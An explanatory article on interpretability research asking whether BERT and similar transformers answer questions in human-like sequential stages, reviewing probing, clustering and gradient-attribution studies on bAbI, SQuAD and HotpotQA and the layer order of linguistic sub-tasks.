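# Do neural question-answering models work through sub-tasks in sequence, as people are thought to?

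## What it would mean for a model to answer a question in steps

Question-answering programs take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. The best are now neural networks, which learn from examples rather than following a written procedure. Researchers have tried to find out whether these networks still work through a question in stages, as people seem to. Answering a small question by hand shows what those stages would be.

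The question "What is Emily afraid of?" comes with a story of eight short sentences. In four of them, wolves fear cats, sheep fear wolves, mice fear sheep and cats fear sheep. In the other four, Gertrude and Jessica are mice, and Emily and Winona are wolves. The answer is cats, which a reader can work out only by combining two sentences, that Emily is a wolf and that wolves fear cats. The puzzle belongs to bAbI, a set of twenty artificial tasks. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated the tasks from a simulated world so that each would test one skill, in this case basic deduction. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) used the Emily story to ask whether a neural network answers questions "decompositionally, in a similar manner to humans".

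A person who starts from the question must solve several smaller problems, which the field calls sub-tasks. One is question type classification, which means identifying what kind of answer the question requires, here a creature or thing rather than a place or a number. Another is named entity labelling, or recognising "Emily" as a name and deciding what kind of thing it refers to. The reader also needs coreference resolution, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, to match the Emily in the question to the Emily in the story. This is trivial here only because the name repeats, and it would take more work if the story later called her "she".

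Then come the relations. Relation classification means deciding how two known entities are related: Emily is a member of the wolves, and wolves are afraid of cats. Direction matters, because the story also contains the fact that sheep fear wolves, and a reader who registered only that wolves and sheep go together with fear could answer "sheep". (The link between "a wolf" and "wolves" looks like coreference but strictly isn't, since "a wolf" describes one animal and "wolves" a whole kind.)

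Only two of the eight sentences are supporting facts, meaning sentences that the answer depends on. "Emily is a wolf" is easy to pick out because it contains the name in the question. "Wolves are afraid of cats" doesn't mention Emily, so the reader has a reason to pick it out only after learning that she is a wolf. The second step therefore needs the result of the first. The rest of the order is less fixed, since someone could also work out what every animal in the story fears before turning to the question.

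### Separate programs and single networks

Language software used to take such sub-tasks one at a time, with a separate program for each. *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a widely used example. The toolkit splits a text into words and then into sentences, tags each word with its part of speech, reduces each word to its base form (so that "wolves" becomes "wolf"), labels the names, parses the grammar and finally resolves coreference. According to Stanford NLP's documentation, *CoreNLP Pipelines*, the modules run in turn, each reading what it needs from a shared record of the text and adding its own analysis. Each module also declares which earlier analyses it requires.

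We can quickly tell whether a pipeline of this kind works in steps. The settings specify the order of the modules, the record labels each intermediate result, and the code shows which module reads what.

CoreNLP analyzes a text but doesn't answer questions about it. As a point of comparison, Weston and colleagues built a system that does both. It ran Stanford's coreference program over the story and replaced every mention of an entity with the first one. A second program marked who did what to whom. A trained classifier then searched for up to three supporting facts, and another classifier picked the answer word. On basic deduction, this system answered 96% of the test questions correctly. An LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a text word by word, got 21%, not far from the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four animals in the Emily story.

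The comparison favours the pipeline, because the LSTM learned only from questions and answers, while the pipeline's training data also marked the supporting facts and its components had learned from other large labelled collections. Even with explicit steps, the pipeline did poorly on some tasks. It scored 17% on questions that needed three supporting facts and 24% on basic induction (Lily is a swan and is white; Greg is a swan; what colour is Greg?).

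The best system in that study was a neural network with steps built into it. A memory network stores each sentence $m_i$ as a separate item. Given a question $x$, it picks the sentence with the highest matching score, and then picks another by scoring every sentence against the question and the sentence already chosen:

$$o_1 = \arg\max_i\, s(x, m_i), \qquad o_2 = \arg\max_i\, s([x, m_{o_1}], m_i)$$

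For Emily, $m_{o_1}$ would be "Emily is a wolf", which then enters the formula that finds the sentence about cats. This original version, which always picks two sentences, got 74% on basic deduction. An extended version got 100%. It took account of word order and learned when to stop picking sentences, so the number of steps could vary. But its designers had still programmed it to search for one sentence after another, and they trained it on data that marked the supporting facts.

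Later question-answering networks mostly lack such a design. Developers train them end to end, adjusting all parts of the network together until the final output is right. No part is assigned to label names or resolve coreference, and if a division of labour exists inside the network, it arose in training without being designed. This changed the role of the old sub-tasks, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Parsing and coreference were once a crucial step in building a system that extracts meaning, but their main uses now include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

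### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks covered here are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through layers in a fixed order. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The larger version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Some other models have 96 layers or more.

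Tokens exchange information through attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of the textbook, explain it with a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. The vector for "it" ought to draw on "chicken" in one case and on "road" in the other. Attention achieves this with a weighted sum. For the token at position $i$ the layer computes

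$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The layer computes the query vector $q_i$, the key vector $k_j$ and the value vector $v_j$ by multiplying the hidden states by learned matrices, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The better the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, the larger the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and different heads can pick up different relations between words.

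Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. It adds the output of attention and the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. It makes steps harder to identify, because something that layer 3 added may still be readable at layer 10. Finding it at layer 10 therefore doesn't show where the network computed it. The order of the layers still gives "earlier" and "later" a definite meaning, because within one pass through the network, a result from layer 10 cannot influence layer 3.

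Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict words in a very large body of text (3.3 billion words for BERT). In fine-tuning, it trains further on a particular task, such as answering questions. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. It is an encoder, which means the sum in the attention formula runs over all tokens. Most large language models instead predict the next word, and in these left-to-right models the sum covers only position $i$ and the positions before it.

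In the Emily story, the sentence about wolves and cats comes first and the one about Emily comes sixth. If the question comes after the story, a left-to-right model cannot have anything about Emily in the hidden states of the first sentence, at any layer, so it has to join the two facts at the sixth sentence or later. BERT could join them at any token.

Models also differ in where they get the facts. In the Emily puzzle, the facts are in the text, and a BERT-style model can answer by extraction, which means marking the stretch of text that contains the answer. A language model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, with no text attached, has to produce the name from what pre-training stored in its weights, the learned numbers that govern its computations. The sub-task of choosing relevant facts then becomes one of recall, which is much harder to observe because there is no supporting sentence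 that the model should have used.

### Two hops and a bridge

Research on recall relies heavily on two-hop questions, which require two facts, the first supplying the subject of the second. A common example is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two facts. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, uses the form "$e_1$'s $r_1$'s $r_2$ is $e_3$" for a two-hop query. Here $e_1$ is Dallas, $r_1$ is "state", $r_2$ is "capital" and $e_3$ is Austin. The unstated bridge, Texas, is $e_2$.

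A model can write down a bridging fact, such as "Dallas is in Texas", before it answers. That sentence then becomes part of the input for the words that follow, and anyone can read it. Written steps like this are called a chain of thought. If the model gives only "Austin", any combining of facts happened in its hidden states, which is called latent reasoning. But the model may not have combined any facts. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, and a direct association between the two names is enough to produce the right answer. Pan and colleagues review evidence that models often take such shortcuts, skipping the step the question was meant to require. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that the model worked in steps.

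### Four claims

To say that a model answers in steps may mean any of four things, which need different evidence.

1. Presence: the hidden states contain the result of each sub-task, for example that the state in question is Texas.
2. Order: these results appear in a fixed order across the layers, the same from one question to the next.
3. Use: later computations take the earlier results as input, so that the model reaches Austin by way of Texas.
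4. Likeness: the steps resemble what people do.

To test whether information is present in a model's hidden states, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a given property from them. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. Suppose a probe can read both Texas and Austin from layer 10 of some model, but neither from layer 9. This shows that the information is present at layer 10, but gives no evidence that the model worked out one before the other.

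Suppose that Texas becomes decodable at layer 8 and Austin at layer 16, and that the bridge precedes the answer in the same way in hundreds of similar questions. This would suggest reasoning in two steps, but the model might still get Austin straight from "Dallas" and "capital". Texas could be decodable only because text about Dallas often goes on to mention Texas, so representing it helps the model predict the next word. A researcher can test this by intervening, which means changing a hidden state while the model runs. In this case, the researcher would overwrite Texas with California at layer 8. If the model then answered "Sacramento", that would be good evidence that it uses the bridge. "Austin" would count against it, though less decisively, because the change may have missed a copy of Texas stored elsewhere.

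In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that linguistic information appears across BERT's layers in roughly the order of the old NLP pipelines, but they warned that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". They also found individual sentences that BERT resolved in a different order, so a model could use its intermediate results on every question without producing them in a fixed order.

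Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between what a network represents and what operations it performs on those representations. What they call the pipeline hypothesis infers operations from representations, since it takes the accuracy of probes at successive layers as evidence of the order in which BERT processes language.

A model's steps can also build on one another without resembling a person's. Suppose that, before the question has any effect, a network works out that Gertrude and Jessica fear sheep and that Emily and Winona fear cats, and then looks up Emily. Every later step depends on an earlier one, but a person who starts from the question and looks for Emily's species follows different steps, and would probably never consider Winona.

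How alike a person and a network are depends on the level of description. Davies and Khakzar borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished a system's goal, the representations and algorithm it uses to reach that goal, and its physical machinery. A person and a network that both answer "cats" share a goal but differ in machinery. The claim that they work alike is about the algorithm. One difference at that level is that people read a text in sequence, as van Aken and colleagues point out, whereas BERT processes all of it at once and can run several stages at the same time.

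## A layer-by-layer study of BERT answering questions

Before van Aken, Winter, Löser and Gers took up the Emily story in 2019, other researchers had examined BERT layer by layer, but mostly before fine-tuning, when it can't yet answer questions. Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned it on question answering first, then followed each token of the question and the text through the layers. They concluded that BERT passes through four phases, in which it groups words by topic, connects entities with what the text says about them, matches the question to the relevant facts, and finally separates the answer from all the other words. *DeformAr* (2025), a work on recognising names in text, still repeats this as a finding about how BERT's layers proceed.

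### Three datasets

The study used bAbI, the source of the Emily story, and two datasets of questions written by people. One of these, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted each answer in a paragraph. In a sample of 192 questions that the team labelled by hand, only 13.6% required combining sentences, while 64.1% required matching the question to an answer sentence with different grammar. Van Aken and colleagues illustrate the dataset with a question about a common punishment in the UK and Ireland. The answer, "detention", appears in a single sentence that lists countries whose schools use it.

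*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents questions meant to require more than one sentence to answer. Crowdworkers were shown paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles, most of them linked, and asked to write a question that needed both paragraphs and mark the supporting facts. For example, to answer which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for, the reader must first find out that the player was Buddy Hield. In a sample of 100 questions, 42% required finding a bridge entity, as Hield is here, and 27% compared two entities, but 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. The standard version adds eight irrelevant paragraphs as distractors.

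HotpotQA texts average about 900 words, but BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so Van Aken and colleagues cut most of the distracting material. They also left out yes/no questions and trained a second HotpotQA model on the supporting facts alone. They used BERT-base (12 layers) for SQuAD and bAbI, and BERT-large (24 layers) for HotpotQA. For comparison, they trained the small version of GPT-2, a left-to-right model from OpenAI. The scores, out of 100, were as follows.

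| Dataset | BERT | GPT-2 | Earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.9 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA with distractors | 56.8 | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| HotpotQA, supporting facts only | 80.4 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
| bAbI | 93.4 | 99.9 | 42.0 |

The usual measure is F1, which reflects how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. On SQuAD, BERT was about level with people, who scored 86.8 in Rajpurkar and colleagues' test. On HotpotQA with distractors, it was far below the 91.4 that Yang and colleagues measured for people. It roughly matched their older system, which scored 58.3 with distractors, though BERT was given shortened texts. The baseline that puts BERT nine points behind that system looks like a mistake, apparently the system's score of 67.0 when given only the supporting facts. BERT often failed on HotpotQA, the one dataset of natural multi-step questions, so that dataset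 is a poor place to observe successful multi-step reasoning.

### Pictures and probes

A hidden state in BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers, too many to plot directly. Van Aken and colleagues reduced the hidden state of each token in the question and the text to a point in two dimensions. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Because a layer can rearrange the whole space, a point's position has no fixed meaning, so they treated only the distances between points as a sign of which words the model represents as related.

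They tried two other methods of reduction and kept PCA because it gave the most distinct clusters. To check that the reduction hadn't created the clusters, they ran k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of groups, on the full vectors. The groups agreed with the maps. But they chose the number of groups by counting the clusters on the map, so k-means could confirm which words belonged together but not how many clusters there were.

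The other half of the study used probes. Van Aken and colleagues borrowed a method called edge probing, in which the classifier receives only the hidden states of the words at issue, such as two entities whose relation it must name. They trained probes on every layer for five sub-tasks:

- named entity labelling, with 18 categories
- coreference resolution
- relation classification, with nine types of relation that have a direction
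- question type classification, in groups such as people, places and numbers
- identifying supporting facts, by deciding whether a sentence matters to a given question

They ran the same probes on BERT before fine-tuning, to separate what the model had learned in pre-training from what question answering had added.

### Emily in four phases

In the early layers, words cluster by topic. In the SQuAD example, one cluster at the second layer holds words about school and another holds countries. The researchers compare this to Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. A transformer also starts with context-free vectors, to which it adds information about position, so we would expect topical clusters in the early layers of any transformer, as a starting point more than a step towards the answer.

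In the middle layers, the clusters begin to depend on the particular text. "Emily" lies close to "wolf", in a cluster that also includes "wolves". In the SQuAD example, "detention" clusters with "schools" and the names of the countries that use it. Van Aken and colleagues take this as the point where the model connects an entity with its other mentions and its attributes.

Next, the question's tokens move towards the facts that answer it, so those of "What is Emily afraid of?" end up near "Wolves are afraid of cats". This is the most interesting of the pictures, because only Emily's species determines which of the story's four sentences about fear is relevant. If the pattern is reliable, it suggests that the matching draws on the earlier link between Emily and wolves. One could test this by making Emily a mouse and checking whether the question's tokens then end up near "Mice are afraid of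 sheep", but Van Aken and colleagues report no such comparison. They write that later layers implicitly use the language information in earlier ones, but one picture of one story can't establish that.

In the last layers, the earlier clusters break up and "cats" is separate from nearly every other token. This is partly because of how BERT gives its answers on SQuAD and HotpotQA. An output stage takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's final hidden state to score that token as a possible start or end of the answer. A model that answers correctly must therefore give the answer tokens distinctive vectors in the last layer, whether it found the answer by reasoning or by a shortcut.

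How early the separation begins is more informative, and Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) studied this across many examples in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and measured, for each token, how well the direction of other tokens' vectors relative to its own predicts the length of those vectors. Across the validation set, answer tokens didn't differ reliably from other tokens on this measure in layers 1 to 8. They did from layer 9, and at layer 12 the two groups were almost completely separated. This fits well with a late phase of answer extraction.

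*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that controlled which layers of a language model could attend to an entity in the text. Layers in the second half copied the entity, but only if earlier layers had also attended to the same position. This is evidence that late layers depend on earlier ones, although the task was copying an entity, not combining two facts.

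The evidence from pictures is much weaker for the three phases before extraction. Van Aken and colleagues drew their samples at random, but they present the phases through two examples that they call representative, with HotpotQA cases in a supplement. They don't count how many questions show each phase, and they mention that some show the question being matched with facts in lower layers. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how examples can mislead. It examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons and found neurons that seemed to encode one simple concept but in fact encoded something far more complex. One cause was that common text collections cover only a narrow range of possible sentences. The study concerned neurons, but naming a cluster of tokens after looking at a handful of texts carries the same risk.

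The same group released *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), an interactive tool that lets anyone look at more examples. They place the matching phase in the third quarter of the layers and report a separate cluster for each hop in some multi-hop questions. The tool computes a new map for every text and every layer, so users can compare which words lie together, but a change in a token's position between layers may not be meaningful.

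### What the probes add

The probes show a rough order. Named entity labelling improves first, coreference and relation classification peak later, and supporting facts are easiest to identify in the last layers. Question type has no fixed place in this order, since BERT-large handles it earlier than BERT-base. The curves also overlap heavily. For instance, the probe for supporting facts already has some success in layers where coreference is still improving.

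This order fits the four phases, but the probes for entities, coreference and relations used sentences from standard labelled collections, not the question-answering texts. They therefore show what BERT's layers encode about language in general. They give no direct evidence that the model labels Emily as an entity at one layer and connects her to wolves at a later one while answering the question about her.

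Only the probe for supporting facts used the question-answering data, and its results differ greatly between datasets. On SQuAD and bAbI, the scores rise through the layers. For SQuAD, however, the researchers defined the supporting fact as the sentence containing the answer, and that sentence is often easy to find. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model, with no neural network, that chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time.

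On HotpotQA, the probe did little better on the fine-tuned model than on the one without fine-tuning, and it never reached high accuracy. Van Aken and colleagues note in a footnote that in the first five layers it gave every sentence the more common label, which yields a decent score without distinguishing between sentences. They take the weak result to mean that the model couldn't pick out the right facts, and they see this as a reason for its poor performance. That is plausible, but the probes still don't support the matching phase on HotpotQA, the dataset designed to require several steps.

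Fine-tuning had little effect on the probes for entities, coreference and relations. Van Aken and colleagues infer that BERT had already learned these abilities in pre-training. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) confirmed the small effect with a closer comparison in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered each of the three probe scores by less than one point, about as much as scores vary between training runs. The hidden states stayed close to those of the pre-trained model through layer 7 but differed sharply in later layers.

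Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension*, found a larger effect without training a classifier. They checked whether the vectors of two related words, such as a pronoun and the entity it refers to, were closer than those of unrelated words. Their questions were real Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages. Fine-tuning made almost no difference through the first five layers. In later layers, the fine-tuned model was better at coreference and at recognising the type and boundaries of the answer, but no better at synonyms or abbreviations.

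The two results are compatible. Cai and colleagues chose only coreference pairs that mattered to a question, while the standard probes use ordinary sentences. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes hidden states much more for text like the training data than for other sentences, so a probe that uses other sentences will tend to underestimate what the model has learned about reading to find an answer.

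Where fine-tuning changed van Aken and colleagues' probe results, the changes matched the needs of each dataset. Question type became easier to read from layer 5 onwards after training on SQuAD, but harder after training on bAbI, probably because bAbI's fixed sentence patterns give away what kind of answer to expect. Identifying the question type seems to have been of little use to a model trained on bAbI, though a person may regard it as a natural first step.

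In the last layers of the HotpotQA model, probe scores for entities and coreference also dropped sharply, while they stayed high in the same layers of the pre-trained model. Van Aken and colleagues explain that the last layers lose general information as they adapt to selecting an answer. An intermediate result may thus be readable in the middle of a network but not at the end, and its disappearance doesn't show whether the model used it or discarded it without using it.

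Merchant and colleagues cut BERT-base down to its lower layers, fine-tuned the shortened model on SQuAD, and found that five layers were enough to come close to the performance of all 12. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each phase happens at a fixed depth. If answering a SQuAD question involves four phases, the shortened model completes them all before the layer where the full model usually matches the question to the facts. The late peak in the full model therefore can't mean that the task needs that much depth. Fine-tuning may simply put the decisive changes near the output.

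### Wrong answers and a second model

Van Aken and colleagues hoped the maps would also explain errors, and they describe two patterns. In the first, the model gives a plausible wrong answer, and the phases look normal but centre on the wrong fact. In one SQuAD case, the model answered "lectures", and the sentence containing that word had moved next to the question while the real supporting fact hadn't. In the second, usually when the answer is far from correct, the phases hardly appear, and the tokens stay in one large cloud or keep their early grouping by topic. Van Aken and colleagues later added that clusters are sharper when the model is confident.

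The first pattern is some of the better evidence that matching affects the answer, since the wrong fact and the wrong answer occur together, but it is still a correlation in a few examples. A misleading word in the passage could both move the sentence's representation closer to the question's and raise the wrong answer's score, without one effect causing the other.

The researchers also made maps for GPT-2 but didn't run probes on it. They had to leave out the first token of the input to see anything else, because GPT-2 treats it very differently from the rest. In the last layer, the question and the sentence about wolves fearing cats stood apart, much as in BERT. So did "Sheep are afraid of wolves", which isn't a supporting fact. The answer "cats" did not stand out from its sentence. Van Aken and colleagues took these maps as a first sign that their analysis extends to other transformers.

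The picture for GPT-2 casts some doubt on the interpretation. GPT-2 reads left to right, so its hidden states for "Wolves are afraid of cats", the first sentence of the story, cannot reflect the later fact that Emily is a wolf. That sentence therefore can't have stood out because the model had worked out Emily's species and then found the matching fact. The other sentence that stood out is the second in the story, so position may be part of the explanation. In BERT, too, van Aken and colleagues found tokens still clustering by sentence at layer 7, which they attribute to the position information added at the input.

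GPT-2's failure to separate "cats" has a similar explanation, and it didn't hurt performance, since GPT-2 scored 99.9 on bAbI and BERT scored 93.4. A model can also answer bAbI questions by classifying the whole input, without marking a token in the story. Van Aken and colleagues trained bAbI models in both formats.

### Assigning roles with gradients

Distances between tokens don't show which words matter to the answer. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) tried to measure that directly in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*. Older question-answering networks had built-in stages that encoded the question and the passage, used the question to select parts of the passage, and predicted an answer. Ramnath and colleagues looked for the same functions in BERT-base, fine-tuned on SQuAD and on DuoRC, a dataset with passages of about 500 words.

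Their tool was integrated gradients, a way of dividing credit for an output among the inputs. They applied it at each layer $l$, treating everything below as a black box that supplies a vector $x_i$ for each word of the passage. If $f_l$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the answer, then

$$\text{IG}_l(x_i) = x_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_l(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ stands for all the passage vectors together, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The method scales every vector from zero to its real value in 50 steps, recording at each step how strongly the predicted answer responds to each word. These steps approximate the integral. The length of each word's resulting vector is its importance at that layer, and Ramnath and colleagues rescaled these scores to sum to one across the passage.

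They then took the five most important words at each layer and sorted them into groups. On SQuAD, passage words that also occur in the question fell from 23% of the top five at the first layer to 12% at the last. Words in the answer rose from 27% to 35%, and words within five places of the answer rose from 9% to 14%. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers connect the question with the passage, while later layers focus on the answer and the words around it.

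DuoRC showed the same shift from question words to answer words, but it gives less support to the claim about surroundings. Nearby words fell from 31% of the top five at the eighth layer to 16% at the eleventh, then rose to 34% at the twelfth.

These results agree with the four phases that the answer becomes more prominent through the layers, but they seem to disagree about where BERT relates the question to the passage. Van Aken and colleagues place this in the upper half of the network, and Ramnath and colleagues place it at the bottom. Part of the conflict comes from what the method measures. Since $f_l$ includes all the layers above $l$, a high score at the first layer means that the word's vector matters somewhere later on. It doesn't show that the first layer itself compares the word with the question. Answer words already account for over a quarter of the top five at the first layer,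 but that doesn't mean BERT has found the answer by then. The share of question words may decline because the network has already copied what it needed from them into other tokens.

Ramnath and colleagues also drew maps, using t-SNE, another method for flattening vectors. Their example is the question of how many times the Broncos, an American football team, have appeared in the Super Bowl. At the first layer, similar words lie together, such as team names and numbers. By the fifth, the question, the answer and the nearby words have mixed, and by the tenth the answer has separated. Van Aken and colleagues found a similar sequence, but with the mixing in later layers. The question words also move away from the supporting words in later layers, whereas one would expect them to be together there if matching happened in the third quarter of the layers. This comparison uses only one example from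 each study, so the disagreement may be due to the choice of text.

The clearest challenge to a human-like sequence comes from how BERT handles numbers. The answer to the Broncos question is "eight", and the passage also contains "four", as part of a team's win–loss record. The vectors for the two words stay close at every layer, yet BERT answers correctly, and Ramnath and colleagues couldn't find the layer at which it tells them apart. They then studied all 799 "how many" and "how much" questions in SQuAD, of which BERT got 87% exactly right. The share of a passage's number words that ranked among its five most important words rose from 5.6% at the first layer to 17.7% at the eleventh. The researchers had expected BERT to consider rival numbers early and dismiss them by the end. Some of the increase may come from the answer itself, which is also a number and gains importance in later layers,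 but in the Broncos example the late layers also gave high importance to "four" and "second".

### The comparison with people

Van Aken and colleagues describe BERT in detail but say very little about human readers. They compare topical clustering to a person's basic knowledge of language, and the linking of entities to the way a reader relates parts of a text. They write that setting aside irrelevant information and collecting candidate answers are "also known from human reasoning". The only work on people they cite in this passage is a 1997 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, which gives a theoretical account of how people divide wholes into loosely bounded parts, a process he called fuzzy information granulation. Van Aken and colleagues neither ran nor cited an experiment in which people read a text and answered a question.

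They also grant that people may take the steps in a different order, and that BERT's phases can overlap. The claimed similarity is then only that people and BERT both do certain kinds of work before answering. Almost any system that relates words to each other and picks one of them as the answer would fit that description.

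## The order in which language sub-tasks appear across layers

Tenney and colleagues reported a pipeline-like order of sub-tasks in BERT, before any fine-tuning, a few months before van Aken and colleagues found a rough order with their probes. The result from Tenney and colleagues is the best-known evidence that sub-tasks appear in a fixed order inside a transformer. How far it supports that claim depends on what it means for a task to happen at a particular layer, which is hard to define when information persists from layer to layer.

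### Edge probing

Edge probing, which van Aken and colleagues later borrowed, puts very different tasks into a single format. The classifier receives one or two spans (stretches of a sentence) and predicts a label for the span or for the link between the two. Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks. Most of the examples here come from the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide".

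| Task | What the classifier decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | the grammatical class of a word | "cross" is a verb |
| Constituents | what kind of phrase a span is | "the road" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | how two words are linked grammatically | "chicken" is the subject of "cross" |
| Entities | what kind of thing a name refers to | "Dallas" is a place |
| Semantic roles | who does what to whom | the road is the thing to be crossed |
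| Proto-roles | finer properties of a participant | whether the chicken acts on purpose |
| Relation classification | how two nouns are related in meaning | one is the cause of the other |
| Coreference | whether two spans refer to the same thing | "it" is the road |

The classifier in the last example receives only the vectors for "the road" and "it", not the one for "wide", which settles whether "it" means the road. If the classifier still answers correctly across many such sentences, BERT must already have put the relevant context into the vectors it receives. Tenney and colleagues trained only the classifiers and kept BERT's weights fixed, so training couldn't change BERT's hidden states to suit the task.

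### Two ways to locate a task

For each task, the probe reads a weighted mixture of all the layers, and it learns the weights during training. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the probe receives

$$m_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Layer 0 holds the vectors that BERT starts with, before any word has exchanged information with another. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ is a learned scaling factor. A large weight suggests that the layer holds a lot of information useful for the task. The first measure of depth, the centre of gravity, is the average layer under these weights:

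$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The second measure uses a series of probes. The first may read only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. Tenney and colleagues made the probes cumulative because a probe on a single layer can miss information that is spread over several layers, or that a higher layer has discarded. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to $\ell$, the expected layer is the average layer weighted by how much each one improves the score:

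$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,[S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} [S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}$$

Suppose that, in an invented four-layer network, the probe gives layer 0 no weight and layers 1 to 4 weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The centre of gravity is then 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.9. If the cumulative scores for layers 0 to 4 are 60, 70, 80, 82 and 82, the gains are 10, 10, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (10 + 20 + 6 + 0) / 22, or about 1.6.

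The task's centre of gravity is near layer 3, but its expected layer is between layers 1 and 2. Both are right because they measure different things. The expected layer depends on when examples become solvable, and most of the examples that need context are solvable by layer 2. The centre of gravity depends on where a probe with access to every layer finds the most useful signal. Layer 4 adds nothing to the score, but the probe can still give it a large weight if it holds the earlier layers' results in a form that is easier to read.

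The measures diverged in the same way on the real network, BERT-large. Scores on many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow cues that are enough to guess many examples, though the model may not resolve difficult ones until much later layers.

The expected layer does not count whatever the probe already gets right at layer 0, which for some tasks is nearly everything. In the data that Tenney and colleagues used to examine single sentences, 89% of part-of-speech tags were correct at layer 0, so the expected layer for this task describes only the small remainder where context helps.

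A task's expected layer is also an average over examples, so a gap between two tasks may reflect only the mix of easy and hard examples in their datasets. Suppose that in both tasks, easy examples become solvable at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 8. If 90% of the first task's examples are easy but only half of the second's are, their expected layers are 2.6 and 5, and the first task seems to come before the second.

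### The average order

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed generally the same order at similar relative depths. Grammatical information therefore seems to become available in earlier layers than information about meaning, much as in the old pipelines.

The tasks also differed in how widely their information was spread across layers. Tenney and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the layer weights and an even distribution, which is zero when every layer has the same weight. The grammatical tasks tended to depend on a few layers, while information for the semantic tasks was spread across most of the network. For relation classification and proto-roles, the weights were close to even, and scores kept improving through nearly all the layers. The centre of gravity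 means little for these two tasks, because perfectly even weights over layers 0 to 24 give a value of 12, which could be mistaken for a location in the middle layers.

The detailed results don't give entity labelling a clear place in the order, although the paper's abstract puts it after parsing and before semantic roles. Older software such as CoreNLP labels names before it parses. The probe labelled many entities correctly at layer 1, which makes the expected layer low, but it kept improving far up the network, and its weights leaned slightly towards the high layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that many names need very little context, while finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a country or an organisation, need much more. If they are right, the model labels some names almost immediately and others late, rather than labelling them all in a single step.

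This matters for question answering because the tasks with the clearest positions are mostly ones that a reader of the Emily story would hardly notice. That reader does need entity labelling, coreference and relation classification, but only coreference has a reasonably clear place in the order, near the end.

### Sentences that break the order

Tenney and colleagues found their out-of-order sentences by following single examples through the layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "smoked" means "beat" and Toronto is a sports team. The entity probe labelled Toronto as a place in the lower layers, then changed the label to "organisation" after the semantic-role probe had labelled Toronto as the thing being smoked. In another sentence, the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. In higher layers, the labels for part of speech, entity type and semantic role all changed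 to fit "china today" as the name of a television network.

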